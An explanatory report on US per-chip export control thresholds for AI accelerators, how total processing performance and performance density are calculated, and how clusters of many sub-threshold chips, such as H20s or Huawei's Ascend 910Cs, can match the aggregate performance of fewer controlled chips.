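# Per-chip export control thresholds and the aggregate performance of many-chip AI systems

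## Chips, clusters and what US export controls regulate

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for exports of advanced AI chips to China, and has since extended the requirement to several dozen other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these controls, decides which chips need a licence mostly by the performance of the individual chip, and its main measure is peak calculation speed. But companies train and run AI models on systems of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips, and the power of such a system also depends on how many chips it has and how fast they exchange data. A buyer who cannot get fast chips can try to buy more slow ones, though how well this works depends on the hardware, and whether it is allowed depends on the details of the rules.

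### From die to cluster

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to multiply large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in a modern AI model. The manufacturer takes a die, a rectangle of silicon cut from a wafer, and mounts it in a package next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the numbers the chip is working on. In everyday use, "chip" means the whole package. Nvidia's H100, the usual basis for comparison in this field, has one large logic die. Nvidia's later B200 has two, as does the Ascend 910C, made by the Chinese company Huawei.

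Packages go onto circuit boards, which go into a server with ordinary processors and network cards. A standard H100 server holds eight accelerators. Nvidia's high-speed links let software use the eight almost as one machine, and engineers call such a group a scale-up domain. These groups have grown to 72 chips in one rack in Nvidia's NVL72 and 384 chips across several racks in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. The Chinese industry calls a group of this size a supernode.

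A slower scale-out network then connects many scale-up domains into a cluster. Counting both directions, an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with the other chips in its server, but typically only about 100 with the rest of the cluster. According to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a December 2024 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a leading data centre at the time might have held 100,000 Nvidia chips, and industry leaders were openly discussing a million.

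### Processing speed, memory and links

Training depends above all on processing speed. A developer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If its utilisation, the share of that peak it achieves on a real job, is 40%, one H100 would need about 500 years. Ten thousand would need about 18 days if utilisation stayed at 40% at that scale.

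How well many chips work together depends largely on interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with chips outside its own package. Developers can give each group of chips a full copy of the model and its own share of the training text. The groups then need to combine their corrections to the model only once per training step, which the scale-out network can often handle. With large models, the work usually has to be split more finely as well, so that several chips share a single multiplication and exchange partial results many times within each step. These exchanges need the fast links of the scale-up domain, and chips with slower links spend more of their time waiting for data.

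Inference, the running of a finished model, depends more on memory bandwidth than training does. The model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters in use from memory. If the same 70-billion-parameter model is stored at one byte per parameter, an H100, which reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, takes about 21 milliseconds to read all the parameters once. The arithmetic for a single token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the processor is idle most of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, so that each pass over the memory yields a token for every user. Processing speed matters again when the model processes a user's prompt, because it handles all the prompt's tokens together, much as in training. Interconnect matters when a model is too big for one chip's memory, or when the operator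 spreads it over several chips to get faster answers.

CSIS cites an estimate by the industry analyst Dylan Patel that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. However, the main measure in the US rules, total processing performance (TPP), covers only processing speed. TPP is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100's TPP is about 15,800.

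### How an export control works

US export controls start with a control list. Each entry describes a kind of product by its technical properties and has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them.

An entry creates a licence requirement, not an outright ban, and the requirement depends on where the product is going and who is buying it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gave examples under the October 2023 rules. An H100 for any buyer in China needed a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. An H100 for a French cloud company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia also needed one, but BIS would probably grant it. An H100 for most buyers in Germany needed no licence, but one for a subsidiary of the Chinese company Tencent there did, because the requirement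 also depends on where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters. The rules are strictest for Country Group D:5, which consists of about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

The licence review policy determines whether officials start from a presumption of denial or weigh each application on its facts, which is called case-by-case review. Much of what the press calls a chip ban is a licence requirement plus a presumption of denial, and officials can loosen it without changing the control list, as they did in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to users in China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and stay within a limit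 on memory bandwidth. The H200 still needs a full licence because its TPP, which is the same as the H100's, is more than three times the 4,800 at which any data-centre chip needs one.

An end-use rule applies to what someone will do with a product, and it can require a licence for a shipment that would otherwise need none. It applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. CSET notes that this includes awareness that a violation is likely, and that a firm is treated as knowing what any one of its employees knows.

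Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's AI chips and HBM, so US controls would have little force if they covered only goods made in America. The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods that foreign companies make with US technology or equipment. In 2020 the first Trump administration used this approach to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, from producing chips that Huawei had designed. The 2024 controls on HBM apply to Samsung and SK Hynix in the same way. CSIS reports that the US government does not expect to enforce its newest product rules against companies inside China, and counts instead on firms in the United States and allied countries, which have more to lose.

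The same analysis gives a practical reason why a per-chip threshold appeals to regulators. BIS has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it relies heavily on companies to police themselves. A manufacturer can calculate a chip's rating once, from its specifications, and every later seller can use that rating. Under an end-use rule, the seller has to find out who is behind a customer and how the customer plans to use the chips, and perhaps keep checking.

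### The rules since 2022

- 7 October 2022: BIS issues its first country-wide controls on advanced AI chips for China.
- 17 October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) drops the test of interconnect speed, adds one of performance density (TPP per square millimetre of advanced logic die) and covers 43 more countries.
- 2 December 2024: BIS restricts HBM and widens the foreign direct product rule.
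- January 2025: BIS publishes two rules a day apart, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing scheme, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), on the checks that chip factories make on their customers.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion framework and will replace it.
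- 15 January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for the H200 class, and caps each product's shipments to China and Macau at half its US volume.
- 31 May 2026: guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) tells exporters that Chinese-headquartered firms outside China still need licences.
- 19 November 2026: BIS requires a licence for chips anywhere in the world that will go into data centres supplying more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other D:5 countries.
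- 3 December 2026: Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backs adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the diffusion framework in May 2025, and accounts often date its "rescission" to then. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the November rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS formally removed most of the framework only in that rule and kept some parts, including the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. The November rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold there would end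 up elsewhere, Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) uses "super intelligence (SI) chips" for the same hardware that earlier BIS texts call AI chips.

Members of Congress are using the defence bill to advance three measures that *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covered in July. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act concerns checks on where exported chips end up. The third measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed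 the defence bill.

### Below the threshold, below the frontier

Nvidia designed a chip called the H20 for the Chinese market after the October 2023 rule. Its TPP is 2,368, under half of 4,800. (A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips with high performance density, and the H20 stays clear of that too.) Now take a buyer who wants 100,000 of them:

100,000 × 2,368 = 236,800,000

That is the aggregate performance of about 15,000 H100s. The threshold of 4,800 does not restrict it because none of the individual chips comes close to that figure, whereas a customer ordering a single H100 would have needed a licence.

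The figure of 15,000 compares peak speeds, and 100,000 H20s are harder to keep busy on one training job than 15,000 H100s. For inference, though, the figure probably understates the H20's performance. Nvidia cut the chip's processing speed but left it with 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, more than the H100 has. The same order equals roughly 119,000 H100s in memory bandwidth.

Officials seem to have seen the problem early. CSET suggests that they may have added the extra threshold at 1,600 because they feared Chinese companies would train large models on greater numbers of chips that each fell short of 4,800. The extra threshold still applies to each chip. The rules add up the performance of chips on a single circuit board, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the limits by mounting several weaker chips together, but the 2023 thresholds do not add up performance across boards. The shipment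 cap of January 2026 and the data-centre rule of November 2026 do count totals, but each covers a narrower set of transactions.

In this debate, "weaker chips" sometimes means chips such as the H800 and its successor, the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US rules so that it could sell them in China. The H800 had the H100's full processing speed, far above the 4,800 threshold, and was allowed under the 2022 rule only because Nvidia had slowed its links to other chips. BIS concluded that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" and brought them under the controls in 2023. Nvidia then introduced the H20, but in April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a licence to export that chip to China as well.

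Public estimates usually put the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP near 12,500. That is two and a half times the US threshold of 4,800 and about a third of the B200's rating. Huawei had no reason to stay below the threshold, because it sells to Chinese customers and needs no US export licence to do so. US rules instead restrict its access to the HBM, manufacturing equipment and foreign factories it would like to use. Chinese buyers can build large clusters from either H20s or 910Cs. If BIS cut the threshold to 1,000, the H20 would exceed it, but Huawei could still sell the 910C in China.

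## How the per-chip thresholds are calculated, and where a chip ends

Whether a data-centre chip falls under entry 3A090 depends on its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density. A manufacturer can work out both from its own datasheet and the size of the silicon. Deciding what counts as one chip is harder, and it matters because BIS adds up the performance of all the processors inside one chip but not of all the chips inside one machine.

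### Total processing performance

Under the 2022 rule, exporters multiplied a chip's "operations" per second by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on. Some complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed, and in October 2023 it tied the measure to one specific step, the multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Nearly all the arithmetic in an AI model takes this form. The formula is now:

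TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because datasheets conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Someone who starts from a datasheet figure can leave out the 2 and multiply by the bit length.

The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. The speed must be the chip's speed on dense matrices. Nvidia's brochures often print a figure twice as high, which applies only when half the entries in a matrix are zero and the chip can skip them.

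The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H100 runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so multiplying its speed by the bit length gives the same rating for both. The rule uses this multiplication so that Nvidia cannot lower a chip's rating by quoting its speed in a different format. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its rating is 296 × 8 = 2,368, or 15% of the H100's.

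### Performance density

A limit on TPP alone is hard to set low. CSET points out that a bare threshold of 1,600 would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also wanted to stop buyers from purchasing a larger number of smaller data-centre chips that, in combination, would be "equally powerful as restricted chips". Its answer was a second measure:

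performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area covers every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that manufacturers have generally used from the 16-nanometre generation onwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) clarified that the area includes fast memory built into a logic die, but excludes HBM stacks and small dies in the package that use older, planar transistors. If a manufacturer stacks logic on logic, the area of every layer counts.

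The H100's logic die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. Circuits that the manufacturer has switched off still count toward the area. A company can therefore lower a chip's density by disabling part of it or by filling more of the die with memory.

### The bands

Together the two measures sort data-centre chips as follows. The last column describes the October 2023 treatment of exports to China.

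| TPP | Performance density | Entry | Export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a | Full licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a | Full licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 3A090.b | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 3A090.b | Advance notice to BIS |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Below 1.6 | Not covered | No licence under 3A090 |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Below 3.2 | Not covered | No licence under 3A090 |
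| Below 1,600 | Any | Not covered | No licence under 3A090 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security kept all of these numbers when it reissued the whole entry in February 2025. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) still used the 3A090.a category in June 2026.

Officials appear to have based the upper limits on one product, Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. It has a TPP of 4,992 and a density of about 6.0, just above the limits of 4,800 and 5.92.

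For chips in the 3A090.b band, exporters can use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter notifies the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) of the planned sale and waits up to 25 days, and BIS can then demand a full licence. The notice must include the number of chips, their value and the end user. BIS told exporters in its 2023 answers that quantity could itself be a reason for concern. It clarified in April 2024 that a notice can cover several shipments to the same customer, as long as they stay within the stated total. Officials therefore look at totals for chips in this band, though no fixed cap applies.

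Chips that the manufacturer has not "designed or marketed" for data centres face looser rules. Those with a TPP below 4,800 fall outside 3A090 whatever their density, and those above it qualify for the notice procedure. CSET expects officials to consider features such as high-bandwidth connectors and how the company advertises the product. The exclusion matters for gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,285 and needs a notice for China. Nvidia then made a slightly slower version for the Chinese market, the RTX 4090 D, whose TPP of about 4,700 puts it outside 3A090. A data-centre chip with the same TPP and the same density, 7.7, would need a full licence.

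### How closely the H20 fits

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 32 points, or 1.3%, below the 2,400 threshold. The H20 uses the same 814 mm² die design as the H100 with most of the matrix arithmetic disabled, so its performance density is about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for that TPP range.

If Nvidia had built a chip of the same speed on a die of 740 mm² or less, its density would have reached 3.2 and 3A090.b would have covered it. To stay outside the entry at this speed, Nvidia had to use a very large die and leave much of it idle. Because the H20 was outside the entry, Nvidia did not have to notify BIS of each sale or report how many it was shipping until the licence requirement of April 2025, which did not change the thresholds.

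Nvidia designed two other data-centre chips for China at about the same time, and each falls just below a different threshold. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.14, just under 3.2. The L2 has a density of about 5.2, which would put it in 3A090.b if its TPP were at least 1,600 instead of 1,544.

### What it takes to match one H100

For chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, the density limits do make it expensive to substitute many chips for one. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 must stay below a density of 3.2 to avoid the entry. Matching one H100 with such chips takes more than 15,832 ÷ 3.2, or about 4,950 mm² of logic silicon, the area of about six H100 dies. Between 2,400 and 4,800 the limit is 1.6, so the silicon needed doubles to about twelve dies' worth.

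A chip with a TPP just below 4,800 would also need about 3,000 mm² of logic to keep its density under 1.6. Standard chipmaking equipment cannot print a die larger than about 858 mm², so the manufacturer would have to put at least four dies in one package, which would be an odd design for a chip with less than a third of an H100's speed.

The table shows what it takes to match one H100 with several real chips that fall below the thresholds. It compares only peak speed. The power figures use each manufacturer's rated maximum and leave out the rest of the server.

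| Chip | TPP | Logic die (mm²) | Density | Number needed | Total silicon (mm²) | Total power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 1 | 814 | 700 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 5,440 | 2,670 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | 8.3 | 5,040 | 2,280 |
| V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 6,450 | 2,380 |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,700 | 609 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 2,050 | 1,430 |

The data-centre chips need six to eight times the silicon and more than three times the power. With the H20, the buyer also pays for 6.7 sets of HBM and 6.7 packages. The memory is useful, though, because the 6.7 chips have about 640 gigabytes between them and can read it at nearly 27 terabytes a second, eight times the H100's rate.

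The gaming card appears to offer the best value in the table because of the data-centre exclusion. Its 24 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory and lack of a fast link to other cards are drawbacks for large jobs.

The bigger gap is below a TPP of 1,600, where density does not matter. A chip with the H100's density of 19.4 but a TPP of only 1,590 would have a logic die of about 82 mm². Ten of these chips would have slightly more combined TPP than one H100, on almost the same total area of silicon, and all ten would be outside 3A090. BIS said the density measure would prevent exactly this workaround.

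Real chips of this kind would be less efficient, because each needs its own memory controllers and communication circuits, which do not shrink in proportion. But even if this overhead halved the density, ten chips would take about 1,640 mm², less than a third of what the H20 route takes.

Nvidia has not built such a chip. The L2, which comes closest, reuses a gaming die with a much lower density. Designing a new chip for a single market is expensive, and BIS could close that market by revising its criteria, as it did for the H800 in October 2023. Ten small chips also have to exchange much more data than one big chip doing the same work. Few companies will probably build such chips for these reasons, which have little to do with the density limit. For a company willing to design small chips from scratch, the effective limit is a TPP of 1,600 per chip, with no limit on how many it sells.

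### Density as a measure of how advanced a chip is

CSET describes performance density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, since better manufacturing packs more computing into each square millimetre. The proxy works reasonably well for comparing successive generations of general-purpose Nvidia chips, but much worse for specialised designs.

TSMC made both Nvidia's V100 and the Hanguang 800, an inference-only chip designed by the Chinese company Alibaba, on 12-nanometre processes. The V100 has a density of about 2.5. The Hanguang 800 performs about 825 trillion 8-bit operations a second on a 709 mm² die, which gives it a TPP of about 6,600 and a density of about 9.3, nearly four times the V100's. Its density is also higher than that of the A100, which was made on a newer 7-nanometre process. The first inference chip from the American company Groq reached a density of about 8.3 on a 14-nanometre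 process.

This is partly because the V100 also has to do graphics and high-precision scientific work, which takes up area and adds nothing to its TPP. The formula also favours short number formats, because a multiplier's circuit area grows roughly with the square of the bit length, while its TPP grows only in proportion to the bit length. A designer who drops the longer formats and fills the die with 8-bit multipliers therefore gets more TPP per square millimetre.

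The H20 is made on a much more advanced process than any of these, but its density is close to the V100's because Nvidia disabled so much of it. A low density can therefore mean an old factory or a deliberately limited new chip, while a factory two generations behind can still make a high-density chip. The small-chip workaround doesn't need a leading-edge factory either. At the Hanguang's density, a chip with a TPP of 1,590 would take about 170 mm² of 12-nanometre silicon. It would be useful mainly for inference, since developers rarely train large models in 8-bit integers.

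Calculation speed is only part of what determines how fast a chip runs a model. Memory bandwidth largely determines how fast a chip generates an answer, and neither TPP nor density includes it. The H20 stayed under the thresholds, with less than half the A100's TPP, but it has about twice the memory bandwidth and so should generate answers faster.

Regulators could also limit memory bandwidth, which would target inference more accurately. BIS used bandwidth as a criterion in January 2026 when it chose which chips would get a more lenient licence review. But each extra limit would give manufacturers another threshold to design just below, and would add to calculations that exporters were already struggling with in 2022.

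### Where a chip ends

The TPP formula adds up all processing units "on the integrated circuit", so the result depends on what counts as an integrated circuit. Dies that share a package count together, so Nvidia's two-die B200 gets one rating. Ten of the imaginary small dies in a single package would count as one chip with a TPP of 15,900.

BIS also makes the package the unit of control in its rules for chip factories. CSET noted in 2023 that factories lacked the means to work out TPP and density from a customer's design files. Under the BIS text of February 2025, a factory must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a. It can overcome the presumption if an approved or authorised designer vouches for the chip's numbers. Otherwise, the factory or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors across all its dies.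 The H100 has 80 billion transistors, while one of the 82 mm² chips would have about 8 billion.

It is hardest to say where a chip ends when a circuit board holds several packages. According to CSET, companies should calculate TPP and density at the highest level of integration, "up to and including a circuit board", because the regulations define integrated circuits very broadly, to include several packages bonded to a common board. But in the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security told a confused exporter that 3A090 and 4A090 control items by "the performance of a single chip".

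The disagreement matters because Nvidia sold H20s to server makers on boards of eight. Each board has a combined TPP of 8 × 2,368 = 18,944, more than an H100's and nearly four times the threshold of 4,800. If BIS had added up the TPP of the chips on each board, the boards would have needed a licence from the start.

The boards' construction probably explains why they did not. Each H20 sits on a small module that has its own circuit board, and eight of these modules plug into a larger baseboard. A technician can replace a single module. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's general definitions, a combination of separate circuits is a "hybrid integrated circuit" only if it is "not normally capable of being disassembled" and contains at least one device without its own casing. An H20 baseboard meets neither condition. It fits the separate category of "electronic assembly", which covers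 connected components that can normally be taken apart. The eight packages also are not bonded to a common board, as CSET's broader reading would require.

This is an interpretation of the definitions, not an official ruling on the H20, but the government's behaviour supports it. Nvidia sold the boards openly for over a year. When officials wanted to stop the sales in April 2025, they imposed a new licence requirement. Eight-chip boards would not have needed it if the existing requirement had already covered them.

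CSET's warning may still hold for packages that a manufacturer solders permanently to one board. If it does, even two H20s would fall under 3A090.b, because their combined TPP would be 4,736 while their density stayed at 2.9. The manufacturer can avoid this by using removable modules.

### A computer full of uncontrolled chips

Boards and complete computers come under entry 4A090, which has no performance threshold of its own. It covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain integrated circuits, "any of which meets or exceeds" the limits in 3A090. Paragraph 4A090.a refers to chips in the 3A090.a band. The Bureau of Industry and Security mistakenly omitted the matching paragraph for 3A090.b and added it in April 2024.

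A server with seven H20s and one H100 therefore falls under 4A090 because of the H100, but a server with eight H20s does not, and neither does a hall with ten thousand such servers. In the 2022 consultation, one exporter asked BIS to exempt computers that contained only one controlled chip. BIS refused, saying companies could then evade the rule by building controlled chips into larger products. It wrote no equivalent provision for large products made entirely of uncontrolled chips.

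The data-centre exclusion also carries over to computers. If a chip is outside 3A090 because its manufacturer aimed it at gamers and its TPP is below 4,800, it does not bring a computer containing it under 4A090. Eight RTX 4090 D cards in one server have a combined TPP of about 37,600, more than that of two H100s, but they do not bring the server under 4A090.

An older entry, 4A003, does add up performance across the processors in a computer, but it counts arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, which matters for scientific simulation and hardly at all for AI. The H20 performs only about one trillion of these operations a second.

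Anyone applying for a licence to export 3A090.a chips, or computers containing them, has to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a purchase order and the "total aggregated TPP" of each item. The licence will generally cover no more than the quantity on that order. An exporter of eight-chip H20 boards in 2024 did not have to apply for a licence, and so did not have to report each board's total TPP of 18,944.

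## When many weaker chips can replace fewer strong ones

Adding up the TPP of a thousand chips gives the most they could ever do together, and no real job gets that much out of them. What a buyer gets from a cluster is:

delivered performance = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation

If utilisation never changed, three chips at a third of the speed would always replace one, at some cost in space, power and money. But utilisation usually falls as the number of chips grows, so the buyer tends to need more weak chips than the peak speeds suggest:

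weak chips needed = strong chips × (strong peak ÷ weak peak) × (strong utilisation ÷ weak utilisation)

Engineers calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens a run processes each second by the operations the model needs per token, then dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends aiming for more than 40% in training. Some recent large runs have fallen well short of that, on Nvidia's chips as well as Huawei's.

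### Why utilisation falls as clusters grow

In ordinary large-scale training, every chip has to finish a step before any chip can start the next, so one late chip delays all the others. Suppose each chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stalling during a step. About 5% of steps would be delayed with 512 chips, and about 56% with 8,192 chips.

When China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, logging and other background jobs sometimes held up the training because they ran on the same CPUs that hand out work to the accelerators. Giving each kind of job its own CPU cores raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 chips but by 5–10% on 8,192, according to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026).

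Breakdowns become more frequent too. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips stopped 419 times in 54 days, according to 陶 (2026) in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, an article for the Chinese trade site IT168. That is about once every three hours, so a cluster of 48,000 equally reliable chips would stop about once an hour. After each stop, the operator has to reload a saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since that copy was saved. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that slow restarts lowered average utilisation from 21% to 18% in one recent run on Nvidia B300s.

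Adding text to each training step also helps only up to a point, after which it barely improves the update to the model. Once a developer reaches that point, adding chips leaves each one with less work per step, but many of the delays don't get shorter.

### How developers divide the work

Developers split training among chips in four main ways, and large runs usually combine several of them. In the table, a "piece" is a small portion of the text used in one training step.

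| Method | What the chips exchange | How often | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Corrections to the model's parameters | Once per training step | Scale-out is usually enough |
| Pipeline parallelism | Results passed from one group of layers to the next | Once per piece at each boundary, in each direction | Scale-out is usually enough |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results of a single multiplication | Typically four times per layer, for every piece | Scale-up domain |
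| Expert parallelism | Each token's data, sent to other chips and back | Typically four times per layer, for every piece | Works best in a scale-up domain |

In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model. The corrections for 70 billion parameters come to about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but a training step can last many seconds, and the chips can send much of this data while they are still calculating. In a variant called fully sharded data parallelism, each chip stores only a slice of the parameters and fetches the rest layer by layer, which saves memory but creates much more traffic.

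In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a run of consecutive layers. The later groups have nothing to do at the start of a step and the earlier ones have nothing to do between their forward and backward work. With *p* groups and *m* pieces of text, the simplest schedule leaves each chip idle for this share of the time:

idle share = (*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1)

With four groups and eight pieces, the idle share is 3 ÷ 11, or 27%. If the developer doubles the number of chips by adding a second copy of the pipeline but keeps the total text the same, each copy gets only four pieces and the idle share rises to 43%. Doubling the chips therefore raises throughput by only 57%. Better schedules can reduce the idle share. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei's Pangu team cut it from 19% to 10.5% by giving each chip several smaller groups of layers.

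Tensor parallelism is more demanding, because the chips share each multiplication and often cannot continue until they have combined their partial results. An 80-layer model needs about 320 such exchanges for each piece of text. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative sub-networks, or experts, in most layers and use only a few for each token. The Pangu and China Telecom models each use 8 out of 256, plus one that every token shares. Different chips hold different experts, so the system must send each token's data to the right chips and collect the results in each of these layers. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* that many operators keep both kinds of traffic inside a single server because scale-out networks are too slow for it.

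A large scale-up domain can also let developers use a different mix of parallelism methods. On 1,024 Ascend chips, the China Telecom team replaced a four-stage pipeline with sharded data parallelism, keeping the frequent exchanges inside each supernode and sending only combined corrections between supernodes. A training step took 31.8 seconds instead of 36.4.

### Communication time and computing time

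Whether the links are fast enough depends on a simple ratio:

ratio = (bytes each chip sends ÷ link speed) ÷ (operations each chip performs ÷ peak speed)

At a ratio of 1, a chip that cannot do both at once spends half its time waiting.

Suppose a group of chips uses tensor parallelism to process 8,192 tokens through one of the 80 layers in a 70-billion-parameter model. Each token is represented by 8,192 two-byte numbers. The forward pass through the layer takes about 14 trillion operations, and each chip sends around 470 megabytes in two exchanges. In this example, the strong chip performs 1,000 trillion operations a second and sends 450 gigabytes a second, close to an H100. The weak chip is a third as fast.

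| Chips sharing the layer | Link speed (GB/s) | Computing (ms) | Communication (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 strong | 450 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 8 weak | 450 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 24 weak | 450 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 24 weak | 150 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

With equally fast links, eight weak chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting than eight strong ones, because their calculations take three times as long but their exchanges take the same time. If all 24 weak chips split the layer, they finish it almost as quickly as the eight strong chips, provided the scale-up domain can hold 24 chips.

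The buyer could also form three groups of eight weak chips, with each group running its own copy of the model. Together, the groups would process more text per second than the eight strong chips. This works only if each training step has enough text to divide among three times as many groups, and if eight weak chips have enough memory for a copy of the model.

In the last row the links are a third as fast as well, and the chips spend about two-thirds of their time waiting. Real systems do some of the sending during other calculations, so these ratios overstate the problem. But a slow chip is a much better substitute if its links are as fast as the strong chip's, which means the buyer pays for three times as many fast links. (DeepSeek had the opposite combination when it trained its V3 model on H800s.)

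### CloudMatrix 384 against Nvidia's NVL72

Huawei used this approach in the CloudMatrix 384, its supernode of Ascend 910Cs. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares it with the GB200 NVL72, the Blackwell version of Nvidia's rack. A petaflop here is a thousand trillion operations a second.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio | 910Cs to match one Blackwell chip |
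|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 | – |
| Peak 16-bit speed (petaflops) | about 300 | about 180 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 1,230 | 576 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The last column divides the ratio of chips by the ratio of performance. The number of 910Cs needed to replace a Blackwell chip depends on what the job needs most. It takes about three for training, two and a half for generating answers, and fewer still for holding a very large model in memory.

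The same figures give each chip's TPP:

910C: 300,000 ÷ 384 × 16 = 12,500

GB200: 180,000 ÷ 72 × 16 = 40,000

Other published peaks for the 910C are lower. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists 230 petaflops for the whole CloudMatrix, which gives a TPP of 9,600 per chip. Training logs used in *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) imply about 353 trillion 16-bit operations a second for each of the chip's two dies, or a TPP of 11,300. Even the lowest of these figures is twice the US threshold of 4,800. The CloudMatrix shows that a company whose chips are a third as powerful as the leader's can compensate by combining many of them.

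The size of the domain is the more unusual achievement. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, report that a chip exchanges data with other servers in the supernode at a rate less than 3% below the rate within its own server. To connect that many chips, Huawei had to spread the system over 16 racks, four of them just for switches. Copper cables lose too much signal beyond about a metre at these speeds, so the connections between racks are optical, and the system needs 6,912 optical transceivers. Nvidia announced a similar 256-chip system in 2022 but, according to Patel and colleagues, never put it into production because it would have been too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

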